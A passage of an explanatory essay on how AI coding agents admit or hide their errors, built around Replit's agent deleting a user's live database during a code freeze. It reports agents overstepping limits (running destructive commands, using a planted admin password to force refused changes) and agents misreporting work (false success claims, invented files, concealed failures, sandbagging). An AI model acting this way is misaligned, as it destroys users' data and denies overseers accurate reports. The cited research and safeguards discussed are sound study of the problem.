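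When Yue asked what had happened, the agent said she had a "right to be upset" and that it would add her request to its memory file as a permanent rule. This was better than a promise alone, because the file survives compaction and Yue could open it to check for the rule. The rule would have fixed the fault, which was that her instruction had dropped out of the agent's context.

Replit's agent had a different fault, since Lemkin's freeze was already in replit.md and writing the rule down again would have added little. A rollback can also erase a written lesson, because it returns the project's files and the agent's memory to the checkpoint. Any rule added between the deletion and the rollback would have to be entered again. Lemkin's next attempt at a freeze, the day after the rollback, lasted a few seconds. The reset may have contributed to that, but the agent had broken the first freeze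 with the instruction in place.

Warnings built into software are not much stronger than written rules. In a case Prisma describes, a request to change one field ended with 87 dropped tables. When Prisma's tool blocks a risky command, the error message names the option that overrides the block, and an agent trying to finish its task may add that option.

Removing a permission works whether or not the agent has any record of the accident. Grigorev removed his agent's permissions after the DataTalks.Club accident. He wrote that he had over-relied on the agent, and *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that letting it make and carry out the changes had removed the safety checks. His agent can no longer run commands or write files in this work. It produces a plan, and he reviews it and types the commands himself. This takes up his own time, which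 is part of what he was using an agent to save.

A narrower restriction limits agents less but leaves gaps. Kaya and colleagues also gave their agents accounts that could change records but not drop tables. On PostgreSQL, permanent losses fell from 59 trials to 22, but nearly all the improvement came from preserving the backup copy. The number of trials that lost original records stayed at 21. Some agents that could not empty a table in one step deleted its rows instead. Others found an administrator's password that the researchers had planted in the data. The password appeared in 106 trials with the restricted accounts, and the agent used it in 24 of them, mostly to make a change the database had just refused.

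Replit's agent could have made a useful promise by proposing a change that Lemkin or Replit could carry out and check, such as giving it a read-only account on the live database during the freeze. The agent could not have made that change on its own authority, but it could have told Lemkin that the written rule had already failed once and that any password with write access left in the project's files would defeat the new restriction.

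## What the agent could own and what belonged to Replit and the user

Replit's agent could have told Lemkin the truth and suggested a safeguard, but it had no money to refund and nothing to lose by deleting his records. Some philosophers would conclude that it could not own the error at all, however good its messages were. Their argument has three premises:

1. Owning an error means being answerable for it.
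2. To be answerable, one must be able to bear a sanction or make good the loss.
3. An AI agent can do neither.

If all three are true, only people and companies can own an agent's errors.

### The case against agent ownership

*Moral zombies* (Véliz, 2021) makes a similar argument. A moral zombie is an imaginary being that acts just as a person would but feels nothing, and Véliz thinks algorithms are a limited version of one. Locking up a robot would be "mere staging", because losing freedom punishes only a being that values freedom. Véliz argues that an algorithm also can't respond to people's moral claims, because understanding what it means to harm someone requires some experience of pain. People wronged by an algorithm therefore seek redress from those who designed it, deployed it and should have supervised it.

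Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, reach a similar conclusion from a literature review and 27 interviews with AI professionals. They argue that sanctions logically cannot affect a system that cannot take in consequences. One interviewee, a professor of computer science, compared an AI system to a dog that bites someone, where the victim sues the owner.

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) defines accountability as a relation between an agent and a forum, meaning whoever judges the agent's conduct. The forum must be able to ask for information about the agent's actions, discuss it with the agent, and sanction the agent. Kun thinks too much of today's AI fails on all three counts. Replit's agent did better, since Lemkin could question it and argue with it, though many of its answers were wrong. But he had no way to sanction it.

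If being answerable only means being able to explain what happened and respond to questions, the first premise is reasonable but the second is false. If it means being open to punishment, the second premise is true by definition, but the first then needs a separate argument that nobody can own an error without risking punishment.

### An employee who cannot pay

Suppose a junior administrator with $3,000 in savings wipes a client's orders, causing a $200,000 loss. She tells her manager within five minutes, shares the exact command she ran, and works through the night to restore the data. Her employer pays the client. Most people would say she owned her mistake, so owning an error can't require being able to pay for the loss.

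Defenders of the argument can reply that she still risked her job. But suppose she was retiring that day and the firm had promised in writing to take no action against her. Her report would be just as useful to the client, and most people would still say she had owned up.

She would presumably still feel terrible about it. This is closer to Véliz's real objection to algorithms, that nothing matters to them. Véliz concedes that nobody can prove algorithms feel nothing, but puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims they do. Véliz also wrote that people can only programme an algorithm and cannot persuade it with reasons. That point is less convincing now, because a language model will often change its plan when a user explains an objection. Véliz could answer that a model can respond to the text of a reason without caring about it.

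Even if Véliz is right about feeling, the objection applies to only part of ownership. An agent without remorse deserves no moral credit for admitting an error, and blaming it may be a mistake. But an indifferent administrator who reports the damage accurately helps a client more than a distraught one who gets it wrong.

The third premise is also open to question. In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges (2024) discuss the philosopher Christian List's proposal to back AI systems with assets, guarantees or insurance, from which the system or its legal representatives could pay compensation. An agent could then formally compensate someone for a loss. In Lemkin's case, Replit would presumably have had to provide the funds, so the result would have looked much like a refund from Replit.

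Such schemes make more sense when nobody can find an owner. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) treats that as the hardest case and recommends ways to hold the AI or an associated entity accountable. Lemkin knew which company had sold him the agent, so he didn't have this problem.

### Four parts of ownership

Ownership of an error can usefully be divided into four parts: truthfully admitting that one did it, telling the people affected, fixing what one can, and bearing the losses. An agent can do the first three as far as its information and permissions allow, but the losses fall to people and companies.

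A log can show that the agent issued a command, whether or not the agent is a moral being, and the agent's admission only has to match the log. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) summarises an argument that authorship requires accountability, so language models can have neither. This is persuasive if being an author means standing behind something, as a scholar stands behind an article, but an agent doesn't have to be an author in that sense to admit that it issued a command.

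*Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) helps explain why the admission can be useful when the apology isn't. They argue that chatbots cannot apologise, because an apology expresses the speaker's own attitude and commits the speaker to doing better. They accept, for the sake of argument, that users can treat a chatbot's factual statements as if they were assertions. This is useful because the statements are about the world and users can decide whether to believe them, whereas treating a chatbot's apology as real gives users only a fiction about the chatbot.

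On this account, the agent's statement "I ran `npm run db:push`" was useful to Lemkin whether or not the agent had beliefs, but its expressions of guilt were of little use. Magnus and colleagues allow that better chatbots might produce informative apologies, for example by showing more contrition for graver errors and declining to apologise for things they hadn't done. Replit's agent fell short on the second point when it confessed to destroying saved versions of the database that had survived.

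### A new session reads the log

Ownership is harder to settle when the agent that caused the damage is no longer the one in the conversation. Suppose Lemkin had opened a new chat the next morning, and the agent there read in the action log that an earlier session had run the command during the freeze. Should that agent write "I deleted your data"?

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a language model as having no "moral history". If it gives harmful advice in one session, it neither remembers doing so in the next nor has any commitment to correct it, unless someone has stored a record outside the model. The philosopher David Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that users interact with a virtual entity bound to one conversation's thread of memory. By that standard, the new session is more like a colleague starting the next shift than the same one returning.

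*The Artificial Self* argues that there are several coherent ways to draw the boundary of an AI's identity, including around a single running instance, the underlying model or the persona. These boundaries did not coincide in Lemkin's project. He had switched between two Claude models, so if identity follows the model, the one that confessed may not have been the one that ran the earlier commands. The persona, Replit's agent, stayed the same. If identity follows the conversation, the rollback complicates the question further, because the restored chat would have contained no record of the deletion.

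Lemkin wouldn't have needed this puzzle solved. The new session could have written: "The log shows that Replit's agent ran `npm run db:push` during the freeze. I have no record of that session apart from the log." This account is true wherever one draws the boundary, and it avoids the phrase "an earlier session did it", which would sound like an excuse to someone paying for one product.

A new session has the full duty to tell the user about an earlier session's error and to help repair the damage as far as it can. Similarly, a night nurse who reads that the day nurse gave a double dose must tell the doctor and watch the patient, even though the mistake wasn't hers. The new session cannot promise anything on behalf of later sessions, so any lasting commitment has to come from the company that runs them.

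### Who controlled what

The simplest way to divide the Replit error is to ask what each party could have changed.

| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Development commands reached live records | Replit | Separate databases |
| Nothing enforced the freeze | Replit | A lock that rejects changes |
| The agent ran a command during the freeze | The agent | Asking Lemkin first |
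| The agent wrongly ruled out a rollback | Replit and the agent | Access to the documentation, or an honest "I don't know" |
| Lemkin kept working on real contacts after the agent had invented data | Lemkin | Test records, or a copy stored elsewhere |
| Lemkin believed that the data was gone | Lemkin | Checking Replit's guide or asking its staff |

Dividing the blame into percentages would be misleading, because separate databases, a working lock or a question from the agent would each probably have prevented the loss. The agent's rule-breaking doesn't reduce Replit's responsibility.

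Replit had the largest share of responsibility because it controlled the most. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) applies a principle from the economics of law that liability should fall on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. Users often struggle to spot a defect in an agent and may be unable to correct it. Replit hosted Lemkin's application, agent and database, and sold them for use together. Providers' objection that they cannot foresee how customers will use their agents and don't want unlimited risk therefore has little force in his case.

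Lemkin had a smaller share of the responsibility. In its list of causes, SaaStr asks "Our fault?" and explains that the team never imagined the preview and development databases would be the same. This is a fair excuse for a customer who was deliberately building without a developer, but a weaker one for leaving the only working copy of the contacts in the project after a week in which the agent had ignored his instructions and invented people. Exporting the tables would probably have taken a few minutes.

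The Stack was harsher and suggested that Lemkin had failed to read the manual, since Replit's quick-start guide said that a rollback reverses database changes. But the agent that told him otherwise was also Replit's, which gives him a better complaint than a customer who never asked. He was careless to believe the agent, and he lost about a day as a result.

The agent was responsible for disobeying the rule against unapproved changes, which was written in the project's instructions. Neither the shared database nor the missing lock forced it to run anything. Calling this the agent's fault identifies where the decision went wrong but doesn't settle who should pay. Only Replit, Lemkin and possibly Anthropic, which made the underlying models, could have done that.

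Nguyen and colleagues warn that long supply chains make it easier to shift blame. One of their interviewees imagined an AI developer blaming someone else's component. Masad did not blame Anthropic in the passages of his post that the press quoted.

### What Replit said and changed

On 20 July 2025, two days after Lemkin reported the loss, Replit's chief executive, Masad, wrote publicly that its agent had deleted production data and that this was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". NDTV and others called the post an apology. The quoted text doesn't include the word "sorry", but Masad did something more useful by accepting that the platform was at fault as well as the agent, since he wrote that the deletion should never have been possible.

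In the same post, Masad promised a postmortem and a refund "for the trouble", without giving an amount. If the refund covered only Replit's charges, it did not compensate Lemkin for his time. Masad also wrote that Replit had started rolling out separate databases over the weekend and was working on a planning mode, in which users could discuss a project without risking the code. The speed of the first change suggests that it either took fairly little work or was already under way, and either would make the earlier design harder to excuse.

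The changes arrived in stages:

- **Separate databases.** Replit announced them with an admission that "until now" its apps had used a single database for development and live customer data, as PulseAugur, a news aggregator, quotes it. The feature was still a trial version in late July, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*. Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases* adds that new apps got it first and that Replit would move existing apps over automatically.
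- **Planning mode.** Replit still described this as a plan in a blog post that named Lemkin's case, which Plushcap (2025) dates to 29 July. Replit later launched it as Plan Mode.
- **Documentation.** Replit (2025) announced on 1 August that the agent could now consult its full documentation. The same update included a redesigned database panel that made the development and production databases easier to tell apart.

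The list includes neither an enforceable freeze nor a postmortem. SaaStr noted at the time that a planning mode would let users ask questions safely but would not truly enforce a freeze. Staying in Plan Mode comes close to a freeze, but users have to switch back to the ordinary mode to get any work done. Replit repaired the weaknesses it had identified but never published which command had emptied the tables.

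### What the agent can touch now

According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can edit the development database but cannot change the production one. It can usually read live data through a read-only replica that Replit keeps up to date. If Lemkin's project had worked this way, the agent could still have seen empty tables and run its command, but the command would have affected only test records.

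Changes to the structure of the database still reach production when the user publishes a new version of the app. Replit uses Drizzle's tools for this, the same family of tools that featured in the agent's explanation in July 2025. The publishing screen flags changes that could remove data and lets the user test the app on a migrated copy. Replit applies the changes only after the user approves them, so the user makes the final decision. That is an improvement, but someone who doesn't read code may approve a change without understanding the warning. One example in the documentation is renaming a column, which deletes the column's data if the user doesn't confirm that the change is a rename.

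The protection covers only the production database that Replit manages, and the documentation warns that some apps use another database through a connection the user added. An agent with a password that allows writing to such a database could presumably still change it. Under an earlier system, copying an app also gave the copy the original's database connection, so both could write to the same records. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after Lemkin's loss.

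Similar complaints have continued. In *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture*, a post on Replit's forum, a user reports that the agent lost the app's production database by connecting to a different one. The user spent eight hours persuading the agent of the error and helping it find the right database. The post is undated but probably from December 2025 or later, since it mentions the database system Replit introduced around then.

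The agent in that case also kept claiming that development and production shared a database, contrary to the project's instructions. It agreed that this was "an agent bug" after the user had proposed the phrase, so its agreement is weak evidence. The line it quoted from the app's startup log is better evidence because it showed which database the app was using. The forum post shows that separating the databases didn't stop the agent from being confused about them, though one post can't establish how often this happens. This time, both the user and the agent had access to the documentation.

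### Whether "I panicked" protects the company

An agent's first-person confession may draw attention away from the people who can fix the problem. Véliz worries that treating algorithms as moral agents lets their makers avoid responsibility and so rewards reckless design. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) raises the same worry about the law. If liability depended on culpability, designers and operators might escape it by pointing to an agent's autonomy, which would give them a reason to control their agents less.

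Nguyen and colleagues describe a case in which an agent's own account did seem to win people over. The agent, running on OpenClaw, proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it. The agent then published a personal attack on the maintainer under an identity that looked human, and for over a week nobody could identify the person behind it. The maintainer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments sided with the agent, mostly in discussions that linked directly to its blog. This is one person's estimate, and the agent was attacking someone rather than confessing, but the case suggests that readers can take an agent's story at face value.

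Lemkin's case went differently, partly because the agent and the company shared a name. He wrote that "@Replit" had gone rogue and that he would never trust "@Replit" again, so his anger at the agent also reached the company's account, and Masad replied within two days. This use of blame fits Altehenger and Menges's account. They accept that today's AI systems cannot suffer retribution, but argue that blaming them can still register a protest, signal a commitment to certain standards and start a conversation among people about what went wrong. They claim only that this gives us some reason to blame AI systems, and leave open whether the systems deserve it.

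The worry has more force when it comes to the cause. "I panicked" sounds like an explanation, and it gave journalists a better headline than an account of how the platform was set up. SFist put the panic in its headline. This may be part of why the missing postmortem attracted so little attention, since readers already had something to blame and a reason for what it did.

But the remedy is a better report, since silence from the agent would have left Lemkin with less to put to Replit. Kun's definition begins with information, and Lemkin could not demand a change to the platform until he had learned which part of it had failed. The agent could have helped by adding the conditions that let its command through:

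> I ran `npm run db:push` during the freeze without asking you. This project has one database, so the command ran on your live records. The freeze was an instruction to me, and nothing on the platform blocked the command. I can't open Replit's documentation on recovery, so I suggest asking their staff.

If the agent had started with the shared database, it would have seemed to be making excuses. Mentioned after a plain admission, the same facts help the user see what to ask the company to change. The agent at PocketOS took the whole blame and left such facts out.

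Replit also writes the agent's standing instructions, and it has an interest in how the agent describes the platform. A company could tell its agent to apologise freely and never mention a design fault, and the user could not tell from the messages alone. Lemkin would have needed the platform's own record of the commands to check the agent's account, including anything it left out about Replit.

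## How often AI agents report their own errors, and what training changes

Lemkin's agent broke a written instruction, misreported its work and described what it had done only when questioned. Later studies have found coding agents doing all of this regularly, though they rarely destroy a live database. According to *SWE-chat* (2026), an analysis of logged sessions between developers and coding agents, users usually discover errors only when they inspect the work. Agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3 per cent of turns.

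### What developers complain about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 20,574 real sessions from 1,639 software projects, logged between September 2024 and April 2026. The researchers looked for moments when a developer objected to something the agent had done. A language model picked out 29,896 possible cases, and a second pass removed those the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two people checked 200 of these and accepted 93 per cent.

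Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58 per cent of the cases. Typically, the agent said that a feature worked or that an upload had succeeded, and the developer found that this was false. Agents broke an explicit instruction in 38.33 per cent of the cases. The two problems often occurred together. In more than a quarter of the inaccurate reports, the agent said it had met a condition set by the developer when it visibly had not.

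The 22.58 per cent is a share of complaints, not the rate at which agents misreport their work. It comes to about 3,600 episodes, or one for every five or six sessions, though some sessions may have had several. The researchers could not count false reports that developers never noticed, or problems that developers fixed without complaining.

The study also can't show how often agents admit their errors. If an agent disclosed an error promptly, the developer may have had nothing to object to, and the episode would not be in the data. Only 1,504 episodes reached a visible resolution. The agent corrected itself unprompted in 2.99 per cent of those, or about 45, and after the developer objected in 91.49 per cent. The safer conclusion is that agents rarely correct themselves unprompted once a developer has cause to complain.

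Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers complained less often per message they sent, but a growing share of their complaints were about inaccurate self-reporting. A change in the tools they used may explain part of that growth. Inaccurate self-reporting made up 26.66 per cent of complaints about agents that run in a command-line terminal, compared with 20.36 per cent for agents built into a code editor, and the terminal sessions came mostly from the later months. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, the share rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

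The researchers found only 11 episodes in which the agent did harm that was hard to reverse. Lemkin's loss might not have counted as one, since a rollback undid most of it within a day or so.

### Bug reports and Reddit posts

In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) began with 16,586 problem reports that users filed about 13 AI models and tools on the software-hosting site GitHub. They confirmed 547 safety failures and sorted the agents' false accounts into three kinds.

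| Label | What the agent does | Incidents, out of 547 | Nearest parallel in Lemkin's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Says it did or investigated something, with no evidence that it had | 86 | The false test result, if the agent never ran the test |
| Fabrication | Also forges evidence, such as a fake log | 53 | The invented people and reports |
| False assurance | Presents flawed or unchecked work so confidently that it discourages checking | 50 | The report that almost everything was working |

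One incident could have several labels, so the counts overlap. The labels describe only what the agent wrote, which makes them easier to apply than the word "lie". In one incident, a developer told an agent to add code without changing existing code. The agent changed a configuration file anyway. When the developer objected, it said it had undone the change and that a comparison of the files showed no differences, but the change was still there. A false claim of repair can do more harm than saying nothing, because the developer stops looking for the problem.

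Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents (nearly 60 per cent) as high or critical severity. In the sessions Tang and colleagues studied, under 9 per cent of complaints involved an agent damaging code, a project or another system. The gap is probably due more to how the cases were collected than to the agents. People seldom publicly report minor errors such as a miscounted list, and Al Hasan and Biswas discarded bugs that had no effect on operations.

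In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) tested whether the number of complaints about a failure reflects how many users have experienced it. They searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 6,623 descriptions of failures, of which 10.3 per cent concerned an agent misreporting its own actions. They then showed 73 experienced users written examples of 23 kinds of failure and asked which they had met. The ranking of failures on Reddit had almost no correlation with the users' answers (0.03). The failures users recalled before seeing the examples did not predict their answers any better. Users also judged the more severe failures harder to notice, so public complaints may miss some of the worst ones.

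### Checking reports against the record

To estimate how often agents misreport their work, researchers need a random sample and a check that does not depend on anyone complaining. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to meeting both requirements. The researchers drew 500 random sessions from the SWE-chat collection, took one report from each where they could, and kept 435 that described work the agent had done. One author compared every report with the earlier conversation and the agent's command records, and another verified the result. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37.24 per cent), and 100 of those reports contained two or more.

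This is the best available estimate, but the standard was strict. A claim counted as excessive if it went beyond what the records established, even if it later proved true. The developers had also volunteered their logs, and nearly all the responses in the collection came from Claude models. The result is evidence that agents often claim too much somewhere in a report, but it doesn't show that a third of reports are cover-ups.

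Yang and colleagues separately examined 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged them. In 69.3 per cent, the agent had overstated its success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the work to the wrong repository. Only its last claim was false, whereas Lemkin's agent had made up data. Sorting out such a problem took an average of 4.3 more user messages and about 13 minutes of the agent's running time, though half the cases took less than six minutes.

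Agents also fail to report errors because they don't detect them. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on features they had to develop over several stages. After an agent failed one stage, it showed no sign of noticing the error in 94.9 per cent of the stages that followed. It noticed the error in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of them.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026) offer one explanation in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, which is that agents declare a request finished once their own tests pass, even if those tests miss a mistake, and then build the next request on broken code. The ten agents they tested completed 95 per cent of requests given one at a time, but only 51 per cent when the requests came in chains of 20. An agent can't report an error it has no information about, so better tests would help more with these failures than more candour.

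### Agents that hide a failure

Researchers can arrange a failure that an agent is bound to run into, then check whether the agent reports it. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks with a broken tool, a missing file or a document that didn't contain the answer. They define "upward deception" as a final report that makes the work look more successful than the record of the agent's actions does, so identifying it doesn't require judging the agent's intent.

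The table gives the average across the 11 models, and the result for Claude Sonnet 4, one of the two models behind Lemkin's agent.

| Problem | What the researchers counted | Average | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent can't open the file | An answer that doesn't mention the failure | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| The file lacks the information | An answer that doesn't mention the gap | 76.4% | 75.0% |
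| The agent can't open the file, but a similar one is beside it | An answer from the wrong file, without saying so | 53.6% | 65.0% |
| The agent has no download tool | No mention of the failed download | 72.0% | 47.5% |
| The agent has no download tool | A made-up file in place of the real one | 22.3% | 17.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | No mention that it is missing | 60.7% | 60.0% |
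| The file to download doesn't exist | A made-up file in place of the real one | 45.0% | 52.5% |

The made-up files are the closest laboratory match to the fictional people in Lemkin's database. Agents invented whole medical records or policy reports, saved them under the requested names and analysed them as if they were genuine. The researchers counted an agent as honest if it gave any hint that the contents were artificial, so the rates for made-up files are, if anything, too low.

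Many tasks made concealment more likely by requiring an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place to report a problem. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the concealment rate for the model GLM-4.5 fell from 87.5 to 52.5 per cent. Telling agents not to guess and to report anything unusual also cut the rate, from 77.5 to 30.0 per cent for GLM-4.5 and from 83.3 to 50.0 per cent for Kimi K2. Lemkin's repeated orders to stop inventing data may therefore have helped, but this evidence suggests he could not have relied on them.

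One result suggests that training can help, within limits. When the file to download didn't exist, GPT-5 never concealed the problem, because it labelled its substitute files as synthetic. Guo and colleagues think this is probably because OpenAI had trained the model not to deceive. But when it couldn't open a file, it answered without mentioning the failure 62.5 per cent of the time.

More recent agents did better on a different set of tasks. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) ran 14 combinations of model and agent software 18 times each and compared the agent's final message with its command log. Parikh counted the runs in which an agent said that tests passed without running any, executed a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and wrote almost nothing about it. Google's Gemini CLI did one of these in five runs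 and Claude Code in two, while most combinations never did. But 18 runs is a small sample, and an agent that does one of these 15 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of doing none of them in 18 runs.

None of these counts show whether an agent hid a failure or lost track of it, but the model's written reasoning sometimes does. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent, built from a Google tutorial, that received an unexpected response from a tool. In its reasoning, the model identified the rule that applied and a way to comply with it. It broke the rule anyway, reasoned about concealing this, and left it out of its answer to the user. This is stronger evidence of deliberate concealment than anything published about Lemkin's agent, but it covers a single agent.

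The software around a model also affects how it behaves. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 harmless coding tasks and found that agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.51 per cent. That is probably higher than in everyday use, because the researchers steered the runs towards situations that had caused trouble before. The comparison between products is more informative, with rates ranging from 4.80 to 57.20 per cent. The agent software accounted for 56 per cent of the variation and the model for 21 per cent. Companies that build this software, such as Replit, can therefore do a good deal to reduce unauthorised actions without waiting for a better model.

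### Training a model to confess

OpenAI has tried to train honesty about errors directly. Developers commonly train a model by scoring its answers, which makes it more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. The score mixes correctness, helpfulness, style and other qualities, so a model can gain by hiding a failure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that adds a second piece of writing with a score of its own:

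1. The model answers the user's request, and a grader scores the answer in the usual way.
2. A system message, which comes from the developer's side and not the user's, asks the model for a report on that answer.
3. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, including unstated ones, and assesses whether it followed each of them. It also lists anything it was unsure about.
4. A separate grading model scores the report only for honesty, by checking whether it is complete and accurate.
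5. This score affects only the report. If the model admits to cheating, it earns more for the report and loses nothing on the answer.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, although the counts were wrong. It admitted in its report that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI tested a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained this way on tasks designed to provoke misconduct. On average, the probability that the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess was 4.4 per cent. Judging by the wording, this is a share of all test cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a hypothetical 20 per cent of cases, it would have left more than one violation in five unconfessed. OpenAI attributes almost all the failures to confess to confusion, including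 cases where the model had not noticed its mistake.

The method relies on an honest report being easier to make convincing than a false one. If a false report fools the grader half the time, an honest report earns a higher average reward as long as it convinces the grader more than half the time. A model that has cheated on a test can support its report by pointing to the line of code that does it. OpenAI checked this by using the same weak grader for both answers and reports. The model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its reports became more accurate until it reported nearly all its violations.

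*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's reports on its own behavior before and after a newer training run. Training made little difference when the model had behaved well. When it had misbehaved, the trained model was more likely to link its misconduct to the particular instruction it had broken, while the model before training was often unsure whether anything had gone wrong.

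The results got worse on one test, which measured sandbagging (deliberately doing badly). The model had read that it would not be deployed if it scored above 50 per cent. After training, it often admitted giving wrong answers but left out its motive, which was to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues call most of these cases borderline. The motive was also the least reliable part of the confession that Lemkin received.

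If Replit had requested such a report after each of the agent's turns, the agent should have listed the freeze among its instructions and marked it as violated, without Lemkin having to ask. He would still have lost the tables, because the agent reports only after it has acted.

### Admitting one's own mistakes, and other people's

Training a model to admit small errors can make it more open about larger ones. *Spilling the Beans* (2025) trained models to admit their own false answers to factual questions, which made them more likely to reveal hidden objectives they had been given. The effect largely disappeared when the models learned only to admit mistakes that someone else had written into the conversation.

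*Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a small add-on to the model to review the model's work honestly. The developer switches the add-on off while the model works and on again for the review, so the honesty training can neither harm the model's work nor make it more careful.

Any such training also has to discourage false confessions. *Did you lie?* (2026) tested three models by asking about traits they had not been trained to have. Llama 3.3 70B admitted to four of these traits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of the relevant questions, while two Qwen models did so in at most 2.5 per cent. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) includes a model trained to imitate a harmless one, so it had no planted fault to confess. It still gave a specific and sinister confession, with details that came largely from the question. Lemkin's agent likewise confessed to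 destroying every saved version of the database, when at least one had survived. Rewarding every admission, accurate or not, would teach models to make false confessions more often.

### What happens when admission costs something

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that made a model less open about its shortcuts. Google had accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but this did not mean that it took fewer, because the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Google cites this as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

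Software engineers know this problem from dealing with people. After an outage, many companies write a postmortem, an account of what happened and why. In a blameless postmortem, the engineers involved describe what they did, saw and expected, and the company agrees not to punish them for it. The team assumes that each person acted reasonably on the information they had, and looks for the weakness that let one mistake do so much damage. People who expect punishment leave things out, and the company then repairs the wrong thing. GitLab's decision to stop naming engineers in its public accounts follows the same reasoning.

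Confession training protects admissions in a similar way, but a model that cheats successfully keeps its reward for cheating and earns another for admitting it. A company that excuses an engineer for deleting a database does not reward the deletion. Confession training therefore keeps the report honest but leaves the incentive to cheat in place. Developers still have to use the reports to remove that incentive, and if they do so by penalising the model for what it confessed, they risk repeating Google's accident.

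Users could unintentionally teach an agent to disclose fewer of its errors if they give low ratings to messages that disclose errors and the company trains the agent on those ratings.

### Telling conduct from words

The main objection to this kind of training is that it may teach a model to sound responsible without changing what it does. The confession's score does not affect how the answer is scored, and OpenAI presents the method as a way to reveal misbehaviour, not prevent it. An agent could keep deleting tables and report each deletion accurately. Goedecke's point that a model cannot resolve to do better applies here too, and Anthropic's instruction that Claude should own its mistakes could change little but Claude's tone.

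The honesty of the reports is also less certain when mistakes are hard to find. Blatant cheating is easy to point out and verify. But if a fault is subtle enough that the grader would accept "no problems found", a false report may receive as much reward as a true one, and nobody learns that the method has failed.

Even if an agent kept making the same mistakes, accurate reports of them would still be useful, because its developer could then restrict it. So it makes sense to measure how accurately an agent reports its mistakes separately from whether it keeps making them.

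To measure unprompted disclosure, researchers can plant a serious error, or wait for one, and give the agent a user who asks no questions. They then count how often the agent reports the error in its next message, using a disclosure threshold like the one lawyers apply to their own mistakes. They have to identify errors from the action log, because user complaints would miss any the agent successfully hid. They should also count false alarms, since an agent that reported trouble after every command would score perfectly on disclosure but be useless.

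Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to break a report into claims and compare each one with the earlier records in the log. It caught 86.98 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 90.93 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 59.71 per cent when the researchers simply asked it whether it could find any unfaithful claims. Checking claims can still miss a command that the agent left out of its report, so the tool needs to be used with a count, like Parikh's, of destructive commands missing from the report. The check should also catch false admissions, as it would have caught the Replit agent's claim about the saved versions.

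An agent that takes ownership of an error, rather than only admitting it, should be less likely to repeat it. Tang and colleagues found that if a developer had cause to complain in one session, the chance of a complaint in the next session on the same project was 51.9 per cent, against 33.6 per cent otherwise. This doesn't prove that agents fail to learn, because some projects are harder than others. A fair test would put a confession-trained model and an otherwise identical one in the same situation where breaking a rule might seem useful, such as a failing query during a code freeze, and compare how often each breaks the rule. It would then repeat the situation in the same session and in a new one, with and without a written record of the first error.
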